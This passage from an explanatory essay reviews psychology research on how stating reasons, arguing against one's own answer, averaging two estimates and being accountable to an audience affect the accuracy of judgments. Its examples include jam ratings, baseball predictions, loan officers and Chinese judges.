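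They also suggest that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. The poster experiment makes this less likely, because the experimenter told the women that nobody would collect their reasons, threw the sheets away in front of them and left the room while they made their ratings. The women might still have wanted to see themselves as consistent.

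Newell and Shanks's larger objection is to the idea that people who give reasons lose touch with the true, unconscious basis of their preferences. They argue that people can be aware of the basis for their judgments both before and after analysing their reasons, and that the analysis simply changes that basis. They reinterpret the stockings study similarly. Suppose shoppers look at the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. They will end up with the rightmost pair, and they will be correct to say that they were judging quality and not position. On this view, Wilson and Schooler's results show that giving reasons can change a judgment, but not that the judgment people would have made otherwise deserves more trust.

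That matters less for predictions, because the outcome shows which judgment was better. But Newell and Shanks note that very few experiments show that giving reasons leads to "objectively worse rather than simply less aligned choices"; the basketball experiment is one of them.

The other reason for doubt is that the jam experiment had only 49 participants and the poster experiment only 43. The robbery experiments in the previous section show how much an effect can shrink when a test is repeated with larger groups. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is an online atlas that pairs more than 4,400 psychological and other findings with later attempts to repeat them. Its list for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the jam and course experiments, has no entry for either. Someone may have repeated them without the atlas recording it, but there is no large registered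 replication comparable to the one for verbal overshadowing. The size of the effect on jam ratings is therefore very uncertain. The course experiment gives firmer evidence because it had 243 students.

### The claim that unconscious thought is better

Wilson and Schooler argued only that analysing reasons can sometimes make a choice worse. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a much stronger claim in his unconscious thought theory, that people facing a complex decision should take in the information and then think about something else. Conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, but in his view an unconscious process with far greater capacity keeps weighing the facts.

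In a typical experiment, people read ten or more facts about each of four imaginary cars, one fact at a time, on a screen. Some then think about the cars for a few minutes, while others solve anagrams. In a 2006 experiment, 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the cars, the same rate that random guessing would produce.

Such a result has several possible explanations that don't involve an unconscious process. Newell and Shanks point out that distraction has to lead to better choices than both deliberation and immediate choice, since otherwise deliberation may just have made choices worse. Few experiments have met both conditions. According to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), in an experiment by Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden, people who chose a poster immediately were as satisfied later as people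 who had deliberated. Deliberation therefore did no detectable harm in that experiment, unlike writing down reasons in the 1993 experiment.

The conditions for deliberation were also poor, because people had to think for several minutes about facts they could no longer see. When John Payne and colleagues let people stop deliberating whenever they liked, those people did as well as the ones who had been distracted. Many participants may also form an opinion while reading the facts. People distracted with anagrams would then keep that opinion, while those told to deliberate would try to reconstruct it from what little they remembered.

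It was also unclear whether the "best" car was best for everyone, because cup holders counted as much as fuel economy in the 2006 experiment. Newell and colleagues later asked people how much each attribute mattered to them and calculated the best car for each person. Most people chose that car, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or chosen immediately. The main contrary result comes from Marius Usher and colleagues, who designed the options around each participant's own weights. Almost 70% of the distracted people chose their best option, compared with fewer than 30% of those who deliberated. Their study did not include a group that chose immediately.

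Attempts to repeat the effect had mixed results from early on. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, did not find it in a study of 98 students. Acker then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence for it, with the largest effects in the smallest samples. A 2011 meta-analysis by supporters of the theory found a modest overall benefit, which depended on details such as whether the distraction was a word search or anagrams. In medicine, where following the advice could harm patients, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) describes the published results as inconsistent.

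Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then ran a large experiment under the conditions that supporters had identified as most favourable. Each of 399 students made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes on a word-search puzzle. They chose among four cars or four apartments, each described by twelve facts. The best option had nine good features, and the worst had three. Students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that was not significant.

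A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also compared the hypothesis that distraction makes no difference with the hypothesis that it helps about as much as it had in six experiments by the theory's supporters. In those experiments, 62% of people chose the best option after distraction and 31% after deliberation. The new data were 7.83 times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the other.

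Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results, including their own. Only 12 significantly favoured distraction, while 4 significantly favoured deliberation and 45 were not significant. The average benefit of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant benefits came from the smaller, less precise experiments. As with verbal overshadowing, this suggests that some null results went unpublished. Correcting statistically for the missing results reduced the average to 0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). There is no good reason to believe that distraction would help a forecaster more than deliberation.

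Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to deliberate for three minutes did not choose significantly better. But all of them worked from memory, and nobody asked them to state a reason.

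## Explaining one answer and arguing against it

The jam tasters and basketball fans gave reasons for their own opinions. People can also give reasons for a possibility someone else suggests, like the doctor explaining a supposed blood clot. Explaining a possibility tends to make it seem more likely, which psychologists call explanation bias. Writing down reasons against an answer tends to make people less sure of it. The effect of having to give reasons therefore depends partly on which side a person has to argue.

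### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, recruited 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans spent 15 minutes reading about the seven teams in one division. Some then imagined that the season had ended with the Montreal Expos in first place, and wrote down any evidence that might help explain it. A control group made predictions without this step. On average, the fans who had explained an Expos win put the team's chance of finishing first at 69%, compared with 46% in the control group, but the Philadelphia Phillies won the division.

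We can't tell from one season which group judged better. But the experimenters had chosen at random who would explain an Expos win, and both groups had read the same material, so the extra 23 points did not come from better information. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the answers were no evidence that risk-taking helped or hurt. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.65. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −0.17, so at least one group must have been badly wrong.

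Such beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) also gave people case studies of firefighters and later told them that the cases were fictitious. Many still believed in the relationship the cases had illustrated, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had worked out an explanation for it.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it could account for the evidence. While they do this, they see the whole problem in terms of that possibility, interpret the evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that fits it. A fan explaining an Expos win might see a young team as promising, when he would otherwise have worried about its inexperience.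 His explanation fits the facts, but he has not checked whether they fit a Phillies win just as well.

If Koehler is right, the bias should appear in any task where people treat the possibility as true, even if they write nothing. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students only imagine the result of an upcoming presidential election. He explained the effect differently, arguing that an event seems more likely once it becomes easier to imagine.

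Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) went further and proposed that people overestimate how likely an outcome is just because the question names it. The baseball controls may be an example. They ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos and thought that four other teams had a reasonable chance. If they had given the Phillies the same 46% as the Expos, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams.

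### Reasons against one's own answer

The best-known evidence that counterarguments help comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability that they were right. Each person answered ten questions this way. For another ten, they first listed all the reasons they could find for and against both options.

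The analysis covered 68 people. In the ordinary condition, their average confidence was 72.0% but only 62.9% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they filled in the table, their confidence fell to 69.7% and their accuracy rose to 66.9%, which left a gap of 2.8 points. Their Brier score, counting only one option, improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so without the table they did only slightly better.

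Slightly less than half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from choosing more right answers and from separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Koriat and colleagues then tested which reasons mattered in an experiment with 200 people. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer and wrote down a reason before stating the probability that they were right. One group gave the best reason supporting their answer, another gave the best reason against it, and a third gave one of each. In the table below, calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right.

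| Reason written | Overconfidence, without / with the reason | Calibration error, without / with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 / 9.4 points | 0.020 / 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 7.4 / 5.2 points | 0.015 / 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 / 5.7 points | 0.012 / 0.006 |

Only contradicting reasons reduced calibration error by a statistically significant amount. Koriat and colleagues concluded that contradicting reasons help and supporting ones do not, and they were surprised that writing one of each did so little. The table is only weak evidence that writing a contradicting reason works better than writing one of each, because calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups. But another 44 people, who wrote one reason for each option before choosing, also did not improve. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who had to write both kinds often gave an objection that merely qualified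 their supporting reason. Forecasters might do the same if every forecast had to include a counterargument.

They thought giving a supporting reason had no effect because people think of one anyway. This may also be why it did not produce explanation bias. The baseball fans explained an outcome an experimenter had assigned them, while these volunteers defended an answer they had already chosen. A forecaster who defends a number she has settled on may therefore barely change it, while one who explains somebody else's scenario may come to think it more likely. The basketball fans are a partial exception, since those who listed three reasons for each pick did slightly worse than those who relied on gut feeling.

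Thinking of counterarguments does not always help. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), a study of how well lawyers predict the outcomes of their cases, lawyers who had to think of reasons why they might not achieve their goals were no better calibrated than the others. They may have already heard every objection from the other side, or they may have wanted to win too much to be moved by the objections, but the result does not show which explanation is right.

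### Explaining a rival outcome

People can also argue against their answer by explaining how something else might happen. In Hirt and Markman's study, some baseball fans explained an Expos win and then a win by another team. Those who explained a St. Louis Cardinals win put the Expos' chance at 45%, as did those who chose the other team themselves. Those who explained a Chicago Cubs win put it at 51%. All three figures are close to the controls' 46%.

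Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins made almost no difference, and fans who did so still gave the Expos a 64% chance. The Marlins were in their first season, and almost everyone expected them to finish near the bottom. Explaining a rival outcome makes people doubt the original one only if the rival is believable.

Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs win did not lead fans to rank those teams much higher. But it did lead them to rank the Phillies higher, a team nobody had asked them to think about. Their average predicted finish for the Phillies was about 2.0, compared with 3.2 among fans who had explained only an Expos win. Hirt and Markman inferred that explaining one plausible alternative prompts people to consider others.

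Another of their experiments used two invented school football teams. Students who explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team no longer favoured that team in their predictions, although the facts they remembered still favoured it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people predict whatever their memories support. It fits better with Koehler's account, in which constructing a second explanation makes people abandon the first.

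These experiments show that a second explanation can undo a bias created by the first, but not that it makes people more accurate than if they had explained nothing. The fans who explained wins by two plausible teams ended up about where the controls had started, and the controls were probably also too optimistic about the Expos. Each group also had only about 20 fans.

### When counterarguments backfire

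Having to list many counterarguments can increase bias rather than reduce it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) tried to reduce hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that it was predictable all along. Participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who listed ten found the task difficult, and their bias increased.

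The likely reason is that people treat the difficulty as evidence. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way an election could have gone differently may conclude that there were few ways, even though she has just written down nine. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants had to list 4 or 12 alternatives to the result of a football game or the 2000 American presidential election. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed that, for the same reason, listing 12 ways to fail has the same effect as listing 3 ways to succeed.

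The difficulty would be good evidence if a knowledgeable person could easily reach the requested number whenever real alternatives existed. But an experimenter can make anyone struggle by setting the number high enough. Koriat and colleagues avoided this problem in their table experiment by asking for every reason people could find, without setting a target. People gave about three reasons per question. An editor who wants a forecaster to doubt her forecast might do better to ask for two serious objections than for ten.

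### Arguments that people only think they have

Trying to argue for a position can also lower confidence, because people find they have less to say than they expected. Psychologists first studied this with explanations of how things work. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood various devices and natural processes, write explanations of some of them and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. This tendency to overestimate how well one can explain something is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings often did not fall when people had to produce facts, procedures or stories instead, so general overconfidence was not the cause.

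*The Illusion of Argument Justification* (Fisher and Keil, 2014) applied the method to opinions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God. They then wrote the best argument they could for each of four of their positions and rated themselves again. Among the 95 people in the analysis, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

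Even the lower ratings were higher than those given by independent judges. Fisher and Keil showed 36 of the arguments to judges, who rated them 3.31 on average, compared with 4.03 from the people who wrote them. People who cared more about the topics rated their own ability more highly, but the judges did not rate their arguments significantly higher.

In a further experiment, participants wrote the case for the opposing side before rating how well they could defend their own. Caring about a topic no longer predicted high initial ratings. But the average rating still fell from 4.20 to 3.47 after they wrote their own argument, so considering the other side had not shown them how weak their own case was.

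The drop may depend on the topic. Fisher and Keil discuss an experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people became less sure that they understood a policy after explaining how it worked, but not after giving reasons for their position on it. They suggest that the results differed because Fernbach's topics were technical, such as trading carbon permits, while their own were familiar moral and political disputes.

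Finding the gap made people's ratings of their own arguments more accurate, in that they moved closer to the judges' ratings. Nobody tested whether their opinions became more accurate, and many of the topics have no agreed answer. In forecasting, lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident. Suppose a forecaster tries to explain a 70% forecast, finds that she can't and drops to 60%. If events of this kind happen 60% of the time, her average Brier score (the version that counts both options) improves from 0.50 to 0.48. But her original forecast may have rested on sound judgment that she couldn't put into words. If the events happen 70% of the time, her score worsens from 0.42 to 0.44.

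The general-knowledge experiment raises a similar doubt about counterarguments. When people filled in the table, their confidence rose with the strength of the main reason for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the main reason for the answer they had rejected. Koriat and colleagues suggested that having to write objections lowered people's confidence in all their answers, while they still used supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. Moving every confidence rating a little towards 50% would also have reduced their overconfidence, without any thought about the individual questions.

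### Averaging two estimates

Assuming that one is wrong can improve an estimate as well as lower confidence in it, if doing so brings in new considerations. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed a method called dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, makes a second estimate based on those reasons and averages the two. The idea comes from the finding that the average of many people's estimates is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, because their errors partly cancel out.

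According to Bownds's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* reports that students who simply guessed again gained little. It also reports that for those who followed the instructions, the average of their two guesses was significantly more accurate than the first guess, and the gain was about half what they would have got by averaging with another person's guess.

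Suppose a student is asked when the English East India Company was founded and first guesses 1640. The correct year is 1600, so her guess is 40 years too late.

| Second guess | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1580 | 1610 | 10 years |
| 1620 | 1630 | 30 years |
| 1660 | 1650 | 50 years |
| 1460 | 1550 | 50 years |

The average is closer to the truth than her first guess if the second lies anywhere between 1480 and 1640. In general, the second guess has to move towards the truth and, if it overshoots, miss by less than three times the original error. It can therefore help even if it is much worse than the first. A guess of 1500 is 100 years out, but it gives an average of 1570, only 30 years out.

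She does not know the answer, so she can't check this for a single question. Over many questions, the mean squared error of the averages is

(*M*₁ + *M*₂ + 2*C*) / 4

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the mean squared errors of the first and second guesses, and *C* is the average product of the two errors. The averages beat the first guesses when *M*₂ + 2*C* is less than 3*M*₁. If the second guesses are as accurate as the first, averaging always helps unless the two sets of guesses are identical. When both guesses rest on the same mistake, *C* is large and the gain is small. The reasons are supposed to reduce *C* by making the student draw on different knowledge.

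Researchers disagree about whether thinking of reasons improves a second guess. Critics who reanalysed the data pointed out that students who simply guessed again often repeated their first answer, which made averaging look useless for them. On measures unaffected by these repeats, the instructions to think of reasons had no advantage. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cited eight studies, including their critics' work, in which averaging a person's own estimates increased accuracy. These studies are good evidence for averaging, but they don't show that thinking of reasons adds anything to a second guess. Other researchers got a larger gain by waiting three weeks before asking again.

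### Supporting an estimate and testing it

When an editor asks the ceasefire forecaster why she said 20%, she can support her estimate with whatever reasons she already had. The general-knowledge experiment suggests that writing them down will change little. If the 20% came from a colleague, explaining it may persuade her that it is right, whether or not it is.

The editor could instead ask her to suppose that 20% has turned out to be far too low and explain what she missed. She might realise that both armies are running short of ammunition, make a second estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. Mill's Roman tested his expectation of Commodus in a similar way when he looked for bad emperors. Some people do this without being told, such as those who expect a critical audience or the good forecasters whose rationales contain a "however".

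Forecasters asked for "reasons" can either support their judgment or test it, and most people seem to find supporting reasons easier to produce. Koriat and colleagues told 66 people to write the best reason against their own answers, and 11 of them wrote only or mostly reasons in favour.

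## Justifying a judgment to an audience

People sometimes look for objections to their own judgments because they expect someone else to raise them. This kind of accountability depends on an audience and can affect people who never write down a reason. The women in the poster experiment, by contrast, analysed their reasons in private.

Whether accountability makes a loan officer more accurate depends partly on what she knows about the supervisor who will question her. If she doesn't know which loans he favours, she may look for weaknesses in every application. But if she knows that he likes lending to builders, she can simply approve their applications.

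### When an audience helps

In their research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically under a fairly narrow set of conditions. Before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares about accuracy and how they reached the judgment rather than about a particular result. Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

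Each condition removes an easier way of dealing with the audience. If the loan officer knows what her supervisor wants to hear, agreeing with him is easier than examining the file. If she has already approved the loan, she has a reason to defend it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) cites a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw on decision-makers whose policy was failing. Those who had insecure jobs and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to it.

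If a loan officer's supervisor cares about something other than accuracy, she may give him that instead. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. If the supervisor looks only at whether borrowers repay, the loan officer may worry about the result without learning how to judge better. If he knows little about lending, he can't tell a good reason from one that only sounds good, so she doesn't need to find a good one. And if she thinks he has no business asking, she may resent the question and give it little thought.

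Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 211 studies of accountability, reporting 266 experiments, in a systematic search that ran to the end of 2016. Averaging all the results would be little help to anyone designing a rule about giving reasons, because it would combine the effects of audiences that make people think with the effects of audiences that make them conform.

### Conformity and self-justification

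Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested the conditions about timing and the audience's views in one experiment, in which 325 people gave opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, while others believed the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. About half of all participants wrote down their thoughts on each topic before giving an opinion, and the rest did so afterwards.

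Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. People who explained how such considerations fit together scored higher. The opinion scale in the table runs from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

| Expected audience | Complexity: thoughts first | Complexity: opinion first | Opinion: thoughts first | Opinion: opinion first |
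|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting an audience with unknown views made people's thoughts more complex, but only if they wrote their thoughts down before giving an opinion. If they gave their opinion first, expecting any of the three audiences made their thoughts simpler. They seem to have spent the time collecting arguments for the opinion they had given. People who expected no audience did not do this, so stating an opinion was not enough on its own to make people defensive.

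People who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions also moved those opinions towards the views of a liberal or conservative audience. People who gave their opinions first did not shift significantly, although they too knew who the audience was. Tetlock and colleagues inferred that the first group had tried to see the issue as the audience would and had partly persuaded themselves, rather than just saying what the audience wanted to hear. Some of the shift remained after statistically adjusting for the thoughts people had written down, so part of it may still have been politeness.

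These results show that an audience can change how people think, but they can't show whether it makes people more accurate, because none of the four questions has an agreed answer. The improvement was also modest. Even the group with the most complex thinking averaged only 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and acknowledging two.

### Better calibration and irrelevant facts

In 1987, Tetlock and Kim used a task with right answers. Participants studied real people's answers to some questions on a personality test, predicted how the same people had answered others, and said how confident they were. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. They also formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, which statistically explained much of the improvement.

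People who have to justify their predictions might claim less confidence just to avoid looking foolish. Tetlock and Kim could check this because some participants were told they would have to justify their predictions after they had read the evidence but before they made the predictions. These participants had as much reason to be modest, but they did no better than people who didn't expect to justify anything. Accountability therefore seems to have helped by changing how people read the evidence. Making a task seem more important does not have the same effect, and it has sometimes increased overconfidence.

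Considering more evidence makes judgments worse when some of it is irrelevant. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), 160 students predicted the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They knew the average grade at their university was about 3.0. Some of them also learned that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Other students had already rated these facts as useless for predicting grades. Psychologists call it the dilution effect when useless facts make people's predictions less extreme.

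The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, in whichever direction the hours of study pointed.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and conflicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts cut the effect of Robert's study hours on students' judgments by nearly half among students who expected no questions, and by more than four-fifths among those who expected an interview about their judgments. Those expecting an interview worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial, and another took his occasional sport as evidence of high energy.

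Tetlock and Boettger designed the experiment to test whether accountable people were thinking differently or just being cautious. If they were just being cautious, their predictions should have stayed closer to 3.0 whatever they knew about Robert. But they made slightly more extreme predictions than people who weren't accountable, both when they knew only his hours and when they also had supporting evidence, such as his enjoyment of intellectual work. The same pattern appeared when students judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

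Only 20 students contributed to each figure in the table, so the figures are imprecise. Robert was fictional, so nobody could check the predictions against his grades. The students might reasonably have assumed that an experimenter would mention tennis only if it mattered, although the instructions warned them that the information might not be useful. But the risk to a forecaster is clear enough. If she knows that eight in ten similar peace talks have failed, and expects an editor to question her, she may start treating the delegates' handshakes as evidence and move away from a good estimate.

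Accountability can also lead people to pick whatever is easiest to defend. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied how adding an option affects people's choices between products. Suppose a shop sells a cheap laptop and a faster, more expensive one, then adds a third that is slightly slower and slightly more expensive than the fast one. Nobody should want the third laptop, and its presence doesn't show whether the extra speed is worth the money. Yet additions like this make people more likely to choose the fast laptop, because they can now point to something it clearly beats. People also tend to favour an option when it falls in the middle of the range. Simonson found that both tendencies were generally stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

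A choice of laptop has no correct answer, but these people let an irrelevant option influence them because it gave them an argument. A forecaster could similarly settle on a number between two published estimates because a compromise rarely needs much defending.

### Being judged on the process or the outcome

An editor could hold the ceasefire forecaster accountable in two ways. One is process accountability, in which the editor asks how the forecaster arrived at 20%, for instance whether she looked at earlier talks, and evaluates her on the answer whether or not a ceasefire follows. The other is outcome accountability, in which the editor ignores the method and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

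Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability with outcome accountability in 1996. People who expected an evaluation of their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. They also used more of the available information, both relevant and irrelevant (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), which helped only when the information was relevant. This agrees with the dilution experiment and means that process accountability is safest when someone has already removed the irrelevant information.

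Outcome accountability made judgments noisier, meaning they varied more in ways unrelated to what happened. Noise lowers accuracy even if it pushes forecasts up as often as down. Suppose a forecaster faces many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70% every time, her average Brier score, counting both options, is 0.42. If she instead says 50% or 90% at random, equally often, her forecasts still average 70%, but her score worsens to 0.50, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

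One explanation for the difference is that holding people accountable for outcomes puts them under stress without showing them how to do better. People accountable for their process know that a defensible method will protect them, even if they are unlucky. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe this explanation in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* but doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations.

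One concern about experiments on process accountability is that experimenters usually left participants guessing what counted as a good process. The participants therefore faced an audience with unknown views, which is one of the conditions under which people think most carefully. Experimenters often told participants under outcome accountability what standard they had to meet. In workplaces, employees often know exactly which procedures their managers approve of, and can follow them even when the procedures are poor.

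The other concern is that one group may have felt more respected by the experimenters than the other. People under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, which may have suggested that someone valued their thinking. Some people under outcome accountability were offered only a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues suggest that even small differences in wording could matter, such as whether an experimenter asks people to help her understand their views or to defend them. The experiments may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of process accountability.

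In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers considered how intelligence agencies should evaluate their analysts. A 2007 American directive listed eight standards for analysis. Most concerned process, such as describing the reliability of sources and considering alternatives, and only the last concerned accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers warned that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. But outcome accountability can also be abused, since managers could raise their units' scores by adding easy questions.

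Being judged on outcomes can also make analysts more or less cautious without making them better at telling true cases from false ones, as can happen with eyewitnesses. An analyst who expects much more blame for missing a secret nuclear weapons programme than for raising a false alarm will report countries on weaker evidence, so she will catch more secret programmes but also accuse more innocent countries.

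Whether process or outcome accountability works better also depends on the kind of judgment. A ten-month experiment later compared the two using forecasts of real events.

### Judges who wrote before deciding

Most of these experimenters studied students. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) tested 145 serving judges from Zhejiang province, China, who were attending training classes. The judges read about three men who smashed a woman's car windows and stole her handbag. She chased them in the car and knocked them off their motorcycle, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or gone too far, and then give a sentence.

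For half of the judges, the case file added that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this case. Liu also had some judges decide immediately, some first write down reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts, and others wait at least a minute before deciding.

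| Before deciding | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 2.04 years | 0.74 years |
| Wrote reasons for both verdicts | 0.96 years | 0.62 years |
| Waited at least a minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years |

Among judges who went straight to the decision, mentioning the bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence. Among those who wrote reasons first, it added about a third of a year, which was not statistically significant. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 to 27 judges, so the true reduction in the bribe's effect could plausibly be anything from nothing to two years. Liu also found no significant differences in how often the judges convicted the defendant.

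Writing took longer than deciding immediately, and judges who only had to wait gave almost the same sentences as those who wrote. The benefit may therefore have come from the extra thought rather than the writing. If so, a court could get some of it by making judges pause. But the case for a pause alone is weak, because waiting barely narrowed the gap in conviction rates, which was about 15 percentage points without a wait and 14 with one.

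Writing reasons might have made the judges less sensitive to every fact in the file, relevant or not. To test this, Liu gave the same judges another case, about a restaurant worker who stole cash from colleagues after his employer withheld his wages. Half of them learned that he had recently been in prison for theft, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Learning this added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. Together, the two cases suggest that writing reasons, unlike accountability in the dilution experiment, reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact without reducing that of the relevant one.

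The comparison is flawed, though, because judges had to write reasons for both verdicts in the self-defence case but only had to explain why their intended sentence was appropriate in the theft case. Arguing both sides could have reduced the bribe's influence, whereas defending one sentence would have done little to change it. Judges who argued both sides were also less confident in their decisions than those who went straight to a decision (64% against 72%), while those who defended a single sentence were slightly more confident than those who wrote nothing (76% against 70%). The experiment is therefore better evidence for making judges argue both sides than for making them justify a ruling.

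Another of Liu's experiments tested whether it matters when judges write their reasons. All 81 judges wrote reasons, some before ruling and others afterwards. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured someone, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Among the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 (65%) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 (32%) among those who ruled first. Writing reasons before ruling made judges follow the law more closely. As in Katz and Zamir's experiments, whether that made their rulings more accurate depends on how much weight sympathy should have.

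In a further experiment, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning in class. This made no detectable difference, but only about 50 judges took part, and they would not be named. Since they had nothing to lose from a bad impression, they may not have felt accountable at all.

Judges sometimes leave the writing of reasons to someone else, as when an American judge has a law clerk draft an opinion. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested a similar arrangement and found that delegating the reasons strengthened judges' biases. A judge who knows that a clerk will find the arguments has less need to check whether any exist, so the clerk may write a well-reasoned opinion for a decision that the judge did not reason through well.

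Judges who write their own opinions can also leave out what influenced them. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges used various legal techniques to justify decisions that improper factors had influenced. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, found that earlier rulings seemed to affect Chinese judges' decisions significantly, though judges may not cite them as the basis for a judgment. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes but rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons. A higher court that checked only the written reasons could not have told whether the judges had read those cases correctly.

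## Which tasks gain from stated reasons and which lose

Analysing reasons made students agree less with jam experts, while listing reasons for and against each option improved people's scores on general-knowledge questions. The type of task may explain the difference. McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested this in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, using two tasks with an objective standard of accuracy. In the "intuitive" task, people predicted how much others would like certain advertisements. In the "analytic" task, they estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon River. Thinking about reasons beforehand made the predictions less accurate and the estimates more accurate.

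Stating reasons could help someone estimate the length of the Amazon. Even if she has no idea of the answer, she may know that South America is about 5,000 kilometres across at its widest, that the river crosses most of the continent and that rivers bend. From these facts she can work out an estimate of 6,000 kilometres, which is close to the true length. Predicting how other people will react to an advertisement involves no such steps. A viewer reacts to it at once, and her reaction may predict theirs better than anything she can say about the slogan.

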